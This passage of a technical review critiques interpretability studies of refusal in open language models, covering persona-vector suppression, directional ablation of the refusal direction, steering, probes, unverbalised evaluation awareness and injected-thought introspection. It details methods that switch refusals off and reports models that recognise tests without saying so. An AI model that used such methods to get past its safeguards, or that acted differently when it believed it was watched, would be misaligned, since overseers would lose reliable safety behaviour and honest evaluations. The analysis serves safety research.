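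| Same, refusal added at 22 | 42.8% | 36.1% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| Same, refusal added at 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 53.7% | 70.0% | 24.3% |
| Same, persona removed at 18 | 1.9% | 46.3% | 28.1% | 46.3% |
| Same, persona removed at 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% | 6.1% |
| Same, persona removed at 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 75.7% | 14.4% |
| Same, persona removed at 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 38.3% | 31.0% |
| Same, random direction removed at 22 | 1.6% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 35.1% |

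Zhong and Li conclude that a model computes refusal in earlier layers and that its persona controls whether the refusal is expressed in the late layers. Adding the signal at an early layer fails, but adding it at late layers works at least partly. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 or 22 brings most refusals back.

"Persona" may be too broad a name for the vector, because several of the withholding instructions explicitly tell the model to refuse. The vector therefore partly contrasts complying with refusing. It points slightly against the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that these values are too far from −1 for the two directions simply to cancel, but cancellation also depends on the vector's length. For example, adding a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the refusal signal by 1.8, which would bring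 a signal 1.5 above the threshold below it. Removing the refusal component from the persona vector before adding it would show whether its effect depends on this cancellation.

The drop in refusals also overstates the rise in harmful answers. Zhong and Li label a reply "degenerate" if it has no refusal phrase and neither of two harm detectors flags it, and they describe such replies as incoherent. With the persona vector added, 56 percent of Llama's replies were degenerate by this definition. However, so were 26 percent of the unmodified Qwen model's replies, and Llama's answers to 50 harmless questions stayed fully coherent with the vector added. Many of the "degenerate" replies may therefore be safe deflections.

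### When removing the persona vector is informative

The removals at layers 18 and 20 look like strong evidence that the effect is confined to a few layers, but both results follow almost entirely from the design. The persona vector enters at layer 20. Removing its direction at layer 18 comes too early to touch it, so the failure there was bound to happen. Removing it at layer 20 cancels the addition. For an activation h, a persona direction v of length 1 and an added amount a,

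(h + av) − [(h + av)·v]v = h − (h·v)v

The added amount a is gone, so the model is in the same state as if the vector had never been added, except that it has also lost its own activity along v. The 96.8 percent refusal rate at layer 20 therefore shows that losing this activity does not impair refusal, but it is not evidence for or against a gate.

Removing the persona vector at layer 22 or 24 is more informative because some layers can respond to it first. In Llama, letting layers 21 and 22 respond lowered the refusal rate by about 11 percentage points compared with immediate removal. Letting layers 21 to 24 respond lowered it by 47 points, and never removing the vector lowered it by 95. In Qwen, letting the first two of these layers respond did not lower the refusal rate, but letting all the layers up to 24 respond reduced it to 38.3 percent, close to the 31.9 percent without removal.

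Removing the persona direction works at layers 20 to 22 and fails at layer 24. Zhong and Li take this as a sign that the persona acts in that band, but the success at layer 22 suggests that most of the damage happens later, so the components that respond to the persona vector mostly come after that layer. Layers 23 and 24 seem to matter most in Qwen, while in Llama the effect continues beyond layer 24. Part of the drop at layer 24 could come from the removal itself, since no condition removed the persona direction there without adding it first.

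The random direction is a weak control because it is almost perpendicular to the persona vector. Removing it leaves that vector in place, so it could hardly have restored refusal. A more useful control would add a random vector of equal length at layer 20, to test whether any large disturbance there stops refusals. None of the experiment's 11 conditions did this.

This experiment does not show that refusal is gated late, because a vector added at layer 20 can only act after layer 20 and so could not have revealed an early effect. It does support the narrower conclusion that the added vector hides refusal without removing its source. While the model reads the request, every layer before the addition computes what it normally would, including any harm signal. Refusal stops anyway, and most of it returns when the persona vector is removed two layers later. Testing whether a model's ordinary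 persona has the same influence would require prompts that change the persona or additions at earlier layers.

### Why the early addition failed

Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left Llama with only 2.6 percent refusals. This failure would be the strongest evidence for a gate rather than a counterweight, but the replies were probably broken text. The classifier flagged 98.1 percent of them as unsafe, yet they averaged only 0.01 on a judge's 0-to-3 scale for leaked harmful information. The unmodified model, which refuses nearly everything, averaged 0.05.

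A separate experiment on the same Llama model shows how this could happen. In *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, adding the refusal direction at layer 12 made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless requests in coherent text. Adding it at a much greater strength made every reply repeat the word "prohibited" to the end. Zhong and Li's phrase search wouldn't count such a reply as a refusal, because "prohibited" isn't on its list.

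Zhong and Li checked beforehand that their early addition could make a model refuse harmless requests. But a harmful request already produces a strong refusal signal, so the same addition may push the activation far outside its normal range. None of the six conditions in their coherence test included the early addition.

Another condition makes it unlikely that the persona vector was blocking the early signal. With the persona direction removed at layer 22, Llama refused 85.9 percent of requests, but it refused only 31.9 percent when Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction at layer 14. If the persona vector had been the only obstacle, the extra signal should not have reduced refusals. In Qwen the drop was much smaller, from 75.7 to 69.3 percent. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the removals instead.

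Unless the early addition's failure can be trusted, the experiment can't show whether the persona vector gates the refusal signal, by stopping later layers from using it, or just outweighs it. A fairer test would use a weaker early addition on harmful requests, first without the persona vector and then with it.

### What the late addition restores

The late additions raise the opposite concern, that they may produce refusal wording without restoring the decision. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, choose refusal vectors only from the first 80 percent of a model's layers. That limit excludes layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B but not layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

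The Llama figures give some reason for this worry. With refusal added at layers 22 and 24, 65.5 percent of replies contained a refusal phrase, while the classifier flagged 53.7 percent as unsafe. Since at most 24.6 percent of replies were unsafe without a refusal phrase, at least 29 percent had both a refusal phrase and an unsafe flag. At most 36 percent, then, contained a refusal phrase and were not flagged. With refusal added at layer 22 alone, that figure is at most 37 percent. The rise from 42.8 to 65.5 percent may therefore consist largely of refusal phrases in replies that the classifier still flagged as unsafe.

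Yet the late additions can't be producing refusal phrases regardless of the request. Zhong and Li repeated them on 50 harmless questions, such as one about the capital of France, with the persona vector still in place, and neither model refused any. Adding the same signal at the same layers restored many refusals of harmful requests, so information about the request must still reach the layers after 22 and combine with the added signal. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test than these 50 easy questions.

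Cheng and colleagues traced how such a signal travels after a researcher adds it. They compared runs with and without a refusal vector in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, and looked for the connections between components that carry the difference. Between 8 and 11 percent of the connections after the point of addition were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect. Some of the most important connections led straight to the output scores, so part of the effect needs no further processing.

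An attention head determines how much attention to give each earlier token and what information to copy from it. When Cheng and colleagues held the attention weights at their values from the unsteered run, steering lost only 8.8 percent of its effect on average. Holding the copied information fixed removed 64 percent of the effect. An added refusal vector therefore acts mostly by changing what information heads copy. Chu and colleagues' detection heads, by contrast, respond to a harmful word by shifting their attention to it. Steering seems to bypass that shift, which is another reason its success is weak evidence of where refusals normally start.

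The later route seems to be shared. Cheng and colleagues also trained refusal vectors in two other ways for the Gemma and Llama models. These vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections found for one vector worked nearly as well for the others. Random sets of twice as many connections recovered less than 10 percent of the effect. A shared gate could lie on this route, but so could relays, amplifiers and the components that determine the wording of a refusal.

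### Which components write the refusal direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) worked backward to look for the earlier components that build up the refusal direction. They call their intervention steering, but it is directional ablation applied to one component's output at a time, before that output joins the residual stream. Each component is a whole attention or MLP step, or the initial token embedding.

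For each model, Siu and colleagues picked the layer where erasing the refusal direction produced the most harmful answers. They then intervened on all the components before that layer and dropped them one by one, as long as the effect stayed nearly the same. The last column shows how often the model gave a harmful answer when they intervened only on the dropped components.

| Model | Components needed | Share of the full effect | Harmful answers with the other components |
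|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 of 35 | 100.5% | 17.8% |

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain these results. In Phi-4-mini, intervening on every earlier component lowered accuracy on school-level math problems by 28 percentage points, but a slightly reduced version of the intervention on the selected components lowered it by only 1.4 points.

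The components that Siu and colleagues selected account for only 50 to 63 percent of the refusal direction's strength, so the dropped ones must supply a substantial part of it, although Siu and colleagues describe them as redundant for refusal. A threshold would explain why removing the dropped components alone has so little effect in two of the models. If the signal is 4 and the threshold is 2, a model that loses 40 percent of the signal still has 2.4 and refuses, but one that loses 60 percent has only 1.6 and answers.

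Attention steps made the largest individual contributions, and MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out. In Qwen3-4B, the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 wrote against refusal on average, so erasing their contributions along the direction should have made refusals more likely. But leaving them out of the intervention made it about 10 percentage points less effective. Perhaps these MLPs start to write toward refusal once other components' contributions have been erased, which would be a form of self-repair.

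The method finds components that write along the refusal direction, which could be sources, relays or amplifiers. It is poorly suited to finding a gate or trigger that works by changing what other components write, as Frank's head in Qwen3-8B seems to do. Erasing the refusal direction from only that head's own output would leave most of its influence intact.

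## Reading what a model still represents once the behavior stops

In the toy model, reading the harm signal after ablating a component shows whether that component is a source or a gate, because the signal disappears only when a source is ablated. In a real model, researchers usually read the signal with a probe.

A successful probe is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a model can hold the same information in more than one place. Suppose the detector's output d = 4 feeds the gate as before, and another component also outputs e = 4 on harmful requests, but nothing involved in refusal uses e. Silencing the detector stops the refusal, but a probe trained on the whole activation would still detect from e that the request is harmful. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the source had survived the ablation.

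The probe's position also matters, because ablating a component such as Frank's head in layer 17 can't erase a signal from earlier layers. A probe in those layers will find the signal with or without the ablation. The words that make a request harmful also stay in the prompt. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore treats probing as a way to study how a model organizes and uses information that its input already contains.

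### Readable signals that a model doesn't use

According to *Before the Choice*, Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can score well on properties a model doesn't need for its task. Sometimes the probe has memorized individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for memorization in which researchers give each word a random label, much as Frank did with whole prompts.

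A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that recognizes particular words and so gets their categories right. A probe for harmful requests could likewise succeed by recognizing words such as "steal".

Even a genuine signal may have no effect on behavior. Elazar and colleagues tested for this in 2021 by removing the information a probe had found and measuring how the model's behavior changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task.

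What probes can read and what affects the answer can differ in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the activation that belong to the objects changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. In the last layer, probes could easily read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

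A signal that survives the ablation supports the gate explanation only if it influenced refusal beforehand. Researchers could test this by removing the signal from the intact model and checking whether refusals fall.

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that a model can still represent content it refuses to give. Working mostly with Llama 2 13B chat, they could often decode the withheld content from earlier layers even when the model's output was safe. They concluded that safety training had added safeguards in particular layers instead of removing the underlying capability.

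The scoring counted any willingness to answer, so it didn't measure how much harmful content the decoded text contained. The decoding also changed how the reply began, and some of the content may have formed only after that. A model can also know an answer without recognizing that the question is harmful, so the result gives little evidence about where the decision to refuse originates.

### Moral judgment after refusals stop

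Reblitz-Richardson looked at what remains in three chat models after an edit that stops them from refusing. The work focused mainly on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The edit kept one layer from writing along the refusal direction. It cut OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero on a mix of borderline and harmful requests.

A probe for moral content in short texts remained 100 percent accurate. On 48 forced-choice scenarios, the model's moral judgment went from 75 to 73 percent correct, a difference of one scenario. The next table shows results for the same kind of edit on a separate set of harmful requests. Its figures for OLMo-3's judgment differ from those above by three scenarios.

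| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

The probe is poor evidence that OLMo-3 still represents the requests as wrong and has lost only the gate that turned this representation into refusals. A probe that is always 100 percent accurate can't show a partial loss, and this one was 100 percent accurate in all three models before and after the edit, including Llama, where moral judgment clearly got worse. It was also 100 percent accurate at all 25 stages of OLMo-3's training that Reblitz-Richardson tested.

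The edit to OLMo-3 was in layer 19, while the study reads its moral directions at layer 16. If the probe also read layer 16, the edit could not have affected the probe's results. And the probe detects moral content in general, which may not be what refusal depends on.

The judgment test is better evidence because it measures something the model does. It shows that OLMo-3 can still tell right from wrong in these scenarios about as well as before the edit. In Llama, the edit removed only about half of the refusals but lowered the judgment score by almost 15 percentage points. Using random directions of the same size instead left the score at about 75 percent. At half strength, the edit lowered the score by 8 points while refusals were still at 90 percent. Llama's refusal direction therefore seems to carry information that the model also uses for moral judgment.

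The result for OLMo-3 depends on how one removes the direction. In another test, Reblitz-Richardson erased it from the output of layer 16 at every token, and refusals rose from 62 to 78 percent. Of the responses to 100 requests, 33 changed from an answer to a refusal and 17 from a refusal to an answer, all in coherent text. Erasing five random directions changed none. Later layers may have written the direction back in, but that alone wouldn't explain why refusals rose.

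Erasing the direction for moral judgment also raised the refusal rate from 62 to 74 percent. OLMo-3 refused twelve more requests and still refused every request it had refused before. So judgment and refusal may not be fully separate in the model, although the erasure might have affected refusal for some unrelated reason.

### What information refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson then used activation interchange to test whether refusal depends on the same moral information as judgment. The experiment used pairs of similar requests. One might ask for help embezzling an employer's money, for example, and the other for help managing it honestly. The swap replaced only part of the activation h with its counterpart h′ from the other request:

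h_new = h + Pₖ(h′ − h)

Pₖ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the first k of 16 moral directions. The transfer is the effect of this partial swap divided by the effect of the full swap. Reblitz-Richardson measured this ratio separately for the model's refusal and moral-judgment directions, just before the model starts its answer. The sweep is nested because each larger set contains the smaller ones.

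| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Swapping random directions had almost no effect on either. A single harmfulness direction, similar to the one Zhao and colleagues used for steering, transferred 33 percent of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow perception of harm and make little use of the model's broader moral knowledge.

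The negative half of this conclusion has better support than the positive half. Swapping all 16 moral directions accounts for only 24 percent of the effect on refusal, but the harmfulness direction accounts for only a third. Even if the two didn't overlap, they would together explain 57 percent, so much of what sets the refusal direction in OLMo-3 remains unidentified.

Since refusal draws mostly on other information, intact moral judgment after the ablation doesn't show that the source of refusal is intact. A probe for the harmfulness of the requests themselves, placed after the edited layer, would be a more relevant test.

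The sample was also small, with only 42 pairs in the sweep. In a related comparison, the difference between judgment and refusal was 21 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −7 to 39. Settling this would take about 140 pairs, by the paper's estimate. The experiment measured movement along internal directions, not refusals. In a separate test with graded severity, OLMo-3 refused only about 17 percent of the most severe requests.

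The main causal claim rests on OLMo-3 alone, and the results from the other models don't all match it. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions at layer 12 transferred 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, compared with 43 and 53 percent in OLMo-3. Llama's refusals seem to draw on much broader moral information, which would explain why the edit also damaged its judgment. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a clear answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson compared directions but did no swaps.

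### Comparing checkpoints from before and after chat training

Ai2 also publishes versions of OLMo-3 from different points in its training, which let Reblitz-Richardson check when the two kinds of direction appear. After 1,000 training steps, the moral directions were already close to their final pretraining form, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The first stage of chat training rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.76, and later stages barely changed them.

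The chat model's refusal direction only slightly resembled the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees, while random directions with a similar statistical structure rarely exceeded 0.07. The similarity did not grow over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints. Noise can't explain the low figure, because splitting the prompts in half gave almost identical directions each time.

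Reblitz-Richardson infers that chat training builds the "refusal gate" almost from scratch. The comparison suggests that the chat model's refusal direction is mostly new, but that direction could carry a signal the base model already had, since training might connect an existing harm detector to a new output route. Reblitz-Richardson also read both directions at a chat-format token, which the base model had probably not learned to use for deciding how to answer. The base model might represent harm more clearly at the words of the request.

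### When a model stops mentioning that it is being tested

The same problem arises with *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Models that reason in writing sometimes note that a request may be a test, and developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting these remarks. But suppressing the remarks might not stop a model from recognizing tests and behaving differently as a result.

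Counting how often a model mentions being tested can mislead, as a comparison of two Anthropic models shows. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. The question itself may have prompted the recognition, so the higher figure doesn't show what Opus 4.6 had noticed during the test.

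In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from mentioning that they were being tested, then checked whether the models still represented this internally. They studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and three versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. For each model, they found the MLP neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed each neuron's activity at its average outside those sentences.

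The models initially mentioned a test in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 of the 1.8 million neurons reduced this to at most 1.4 percent, with no large decline in accuracy on general tests. Fixing random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

The researchers built a probe from texts labeled "testing" or "deployment" to look for unspoken recognition in QwQ-32B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.814 on 120 new texts. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen testing text higher than a randomly chosen deployment text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers also used these 120 texts to choose the probe's layer.

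They then gave the model the same text with and without the intervention, so any difference in the probe's score had to come from inside the model. The table shows how far the score fell when they held 30,000 neurons fixed.

| Text | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that mention a test | 4.09 | 0.48 |
| Prompts alone, before any reasoning | 1.98 | 1.07 |

The intervention therefore did more than stop the model from writing the remarks. But the prompts are the better test of unspoken recognition, and intervening on random neurons produced more than half of the drop there. The probe's score also has no natural scale, so a fall of 1.98 doesn't show how much of the signal remained.

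The probe may partly measure a tendency to talk about testing. It reads the input to the last layer, where activations mostly determine the next word, and many of the neurons fixed by Feng and colleagues directly promote words such as "test". Recognition of tests could survive in earlier layers, or in a form the probe doesn't detect. The experiment makes it unlikely that the intervention only blocked the words and left the model's internal state intact, but it can't show that the model no longer recognizes tests.

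### Why refusals fell along with the remarks

The same intervention also made QwQ-32B refuse less. Fewer remarks about possibly being tested can't fully explain the drop, because Feng and colleagues also found it on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. On those questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while fixing random neurons lowered them to 54.5 percent.

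Another possibility is that the neurons write along the refusal direction themselves. To test this, the researchers repeated the intervention but kept each affected layer's output along that direction unchanged. The remarks stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals returned. Their estimates for the whole drop were:

- 48 to 57 percent from the neurons' output along the refusal direction
- at most 4 to 10 percent from the missing remarks
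- at most 39 to 47 percent from weaker unspoken awareness, a share that also includes any other internal changes

The shares depend on what the researchers held fixed, as in Pearl's aspirin example. They measured the effect of the refusal direction only after removing the neurons' other contributions, and a different order could give different shares. Still, the same neurons contribute to both remarks and refusals, so the fact that both fall together is weak evidence that awareness of a test causes refusal.

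### Recognition that models rarely mention

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what probes can read with what models write, without ablating anything. They tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, the probe distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary user requests with an AUROC above 0.7.

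The models rarely mentioned a test. A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to 1,000 benchmark prompts. The probe's score on a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted this better than the probe.

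A probe can therefore find a difference between tests and ordinary use inside a model that almost never mentions it. This doesn't show that the model recognizes each test, because the benchmark questions and user requests also differed in topic, style and length. The probe may have picked up some of those differences, although its training pairs were closely matched. The weak correlation is also hard to interpret, because the model mentioned being tested so rarely that there was little to predict.

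Steering toward "evaluation" did increase the remarks. On the judge's scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B but only about 0.2 in the larger OLMo 3 model. As with refusal, this shows the direction can influence what a model writes, but not that the direction normally produces the remarks.

OLMo 3's training stages give some evidence that a model's representation and its behavior can change separately. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe's direction barely moved after the first stage of fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages. But the share of answers showing any sign of awareness rose from 3.4 percent after that stage to 6.1 percent in the final reasoning model. Feng and colleagues also saw a large rise in remarks showing awareness after the last stage, reinforcement learning.

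### A model with a built-in label

None of these studies could check a probe against cases where the researchers knew whether the model had recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases with a *model organism*, a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and not to discuss the test in its reasoning. The symbol then serves as a label for unspoken awareness of the test.

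How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5 percent of answers normally, in 94 percent when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation, and in none when the prompt said it was not one. Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using probes and two newer tools. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation will promote through the later layers, and an Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the best median AUROC across four benchmarks.

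| Method | Versions tried | Best median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 22 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracles | 18 | 0.632 |

These results are the best of many attempts, so they probably overstate how well each method would do on new data. On one of the four benchmarks, all three methods did about as well as guessing.

The methods' poor results may be partly due to an imperfect label. The symbol mostly follows cues such as multiple-choice formats. It appears on nearly every question of a standard knowledge test but rarely on safety tests, even though the original model sometimes remarked there that the user seemed to be testing it. The model may therefore be aware of a test even when it doesn't write the symbol. It might also recognize a test only later in its reasoning, after the point where the researchers read its activations. Writing a symbol is still a way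 of expressing awareness, so a model that gives no sign at all could be harder to read. The study covers only one such model, so the methods could work better on others.

One of the ten probes came from the same earlier work as the 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. At the position where the probes worked best, this probe's median AUROC was 0.485, no better than guessing. Yet steering along its direction raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5 to 41 percent. A direction can influence a behavior without predicting when the behavior will occur, much as in the image models that count objects. It can also distinguish benchmarks from ordinary requests without identifying which prompts a model recognizes as tests. Feng and colleagues' probe was built from different texts, but it too has been checked only against those texts' labels, so the fall in its score is uncertain evidence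 that recognition declined.

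## Tracing the features that hold back an answer

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model has recognized a test, but they know when they have changed its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses such changes to study how a model reports on its internal state. The study is useful here, even though the reports aren't safety decisions, because the researchers supply the original signal and can follow it to the answer. They looked separately for features that carry the evidence and features that hold back the answer.

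The task comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, the researchers take the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its mind, add the vector on half the trials, and ask whether the model detects anything.

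The main experiments used Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and added the vector at layer 37. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injected thought in 38 percent of the trials with one and in none of the trials without one. The detection rate ranged from 100 percent for garlic to zero for silk.

### Evidence features and gate features

To find gates, the researchers took the 200 transcoder features whose direct logit attribution favored "No" most strongly. In ordinary text, many of these features respond just before a "no". In the task, they tend to be most active when there is no injection, and an injection lowers their activity.

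To find what lowers the gates' activity, the researchers looked for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output weights oppose the gates. Hundreds of thousands of features qualified. Some respond to one subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections. They are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, while the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. In the proposed circuit, the injected vector activates these evidence features, which suppress the gates, and the model then stops giving its default "No".

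The researchers tested the link by resetting the evidence features to their values from a run without an injection. For six example concepts, the top gate's activity rose from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting features with only weak links to the gate changed little. Some increase was expected because the researchers had selected features whose weights oppose the gates, but the effect was large.

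The next table compares the two groups. For the last row, the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and checked whether the model could name the concept. It did so 57.7 percent of the time before any reset.

| | Evidence features | Gate features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 441,000 | Up to 200 |
| Detection, injected run | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Detection after reset to uninjected values | 13.8% | 10.1% |
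| Detection after inserting injected values into an uninjected run | About 10.5% | Up to 25.1% |
| Concept named after reset | 38.3% | 46.2% |

Inserting the evidence features' values raised detection less than half as much as changing the gates directly. If those features carried the whole signal, inserting their values should have quieted the gates and raised detection at least as much. The evidence features therefore act like a source of the signal, but not the complete one, and the rest probably reaches the gates by other routes, such as attention layers or the part of the MLPs that transcoders don't capture.

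The gates pass on evidence of an injected thought as well as letting a signal through. Setting them to the values they take during an injection made the model report an injected thought in up to a quarter of trials, even though there was none. This makes them closer to triggers, although they act by becoming less active. They could also be counterweights, since the researchers chose them because they push directly toward "No". Injecting a thought more strongly while holding the gates at their uninjected level would help to settle this, because a stronger signal could outweigh a counterweight but could not get past a closed gate.

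With the gates reset, the model usually denied noticing anything but still named the concept almost half the time, so information about the concept had clearly survived. This is weaker evidence that the model still detected an *injection*, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects it.

### When "ablation" turns a component on

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses "ablation" for resetting both the evidence features and the gates to their uninjected values. The word fits the evidence features, because their uninjected values are low. But the gates are most active without an injection, so resetting them turns them back on. Detection falls from 39.5 to 10.1 percent because the default "No" returns, not because the model has lost a part it needs.

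A toy example shows how much the result depends on the replacement value. Evidence e lowers the gate's activity to g = 4 − e, and the model answers "Yes" if R = 2 − g is above zero. Without an injection, e is 0 and g is 4; with one, e is 3 and g is 1.

| Gate activity | Injected run | Uninjected run |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 − 1 = 1, "Yes" | 2 − 4 = −2, "No" |
| Set to its uninjected value, 4 | −2, "No" | −2, "No" |
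| Set to the average, 2.5 | −0.5, "No" | −0.5, "No" |
| Set to zero | 2, "Yes" | 2, "Yes" |

A researcher who resets the gate to 4 would report that ablating it abolishes detection. One who sets it to zero would report that detection survives and that the model now also detects injections that never happened. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, resetting the gate to 4 is a dose of −1, setting it to its average is a dose of 0, and setting it to zero is a dose of about 1.67. Setting it to zero therefore makes the sign of an injection two thirds stronger than at a dose of 1.

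The same problem could affect searches for refusal components. Suppose a model has an inhibitory gate that prevents refusals of harmless requests and is near zero on harmful ones. Researchers who zero components on harmful requests and look for lost refusals would miss the gate, because zeroing it there changes almost nothing. They would find it only if they also zeroed components on harmless requests and looked for new refusals.

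### Erasing the refusal direction

Chat models often deny having thoughts or internal states. The researchers suspected that refusal training had taught Gemma this denial, so they erased its refusal direction, tuning the strength of the erasure separately for 14 groups of layers. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent. These figures come from a weaker injection than in the main experiments, because stronger injections made the edited model incoherent.

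After the edit, the gate features were still most active without an injection, and their activity still fell as the injection grew stronger. The refusal direction must therefore restrain the answer in some way that leaves these gates in place.

The edit may have raised the detection rate only by lowering the model's threshold for answering "Yes", without making it better at telling trials with an injection from trials without one. Suppose the model answers "Yes" when an internal signal passes a threshold, and the signal follows a normal curve of the same width with and without an injection. The rates after the edit then imply that the centers of the two curves are 1.8 standard deviations apart. If they were equally far apart before the edit, a detection rate of 10.8 percent would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, which could easily show up as zero. If only the threshold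 changed, the evidence was already present before the edit, and the refusal direction only affected how much of it the model needed to answer "Yes".

The researchers repeated the test on four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using the scores for "Yes" and "No" instead of full answers. Across these models and Gemma, the largest gain in detection over false positives ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points. Erasing a random direction of the same size mostly brought no gain, so the improvement probably didn't come from general damage to the model.

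### Does an injection just favor "Yes"?

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that injecting a vector into Llama-3.1-8B could make it more likely to answer "Yes" regardless of the question. The model seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3 percent accuracy, but the same injections moved it just as far toward "Yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999.

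*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation in the same model but takes it as a sign of genuine detection. That reading is hard to defend because a general push toward "Yes" would shift the answers to both questions together.

Results from other models are mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found no increase in Claude Opus 4.1's "Yes" answers to unrelated questions. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections shifted the probability of "Yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong. The largest shift on questions about the injection itself was 39.1 points. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) kept the framing of the task but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At the most effective layer,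 the model answered "Yes" in 12 to 16 percent of runs with injections and in none of the control runs.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers three replies for Gemma3-27B:

- If one "Yes" direction explained detection, swapping only that part of the vectors between well-detected and poorly detected concepts should reverse their results. The swap lowered detection of the first group from 66.1 to 39.0 percent, but swapping everything *except* that part lowered it almost as much, to 44.4 percent.
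- A vector and its opposite can't both push toward "Yes" along one direction. But for 23.3 percent of pairs of well-detected concepts, the model reported an injection whether the researchers added the difference between the two vectors or its reverse.
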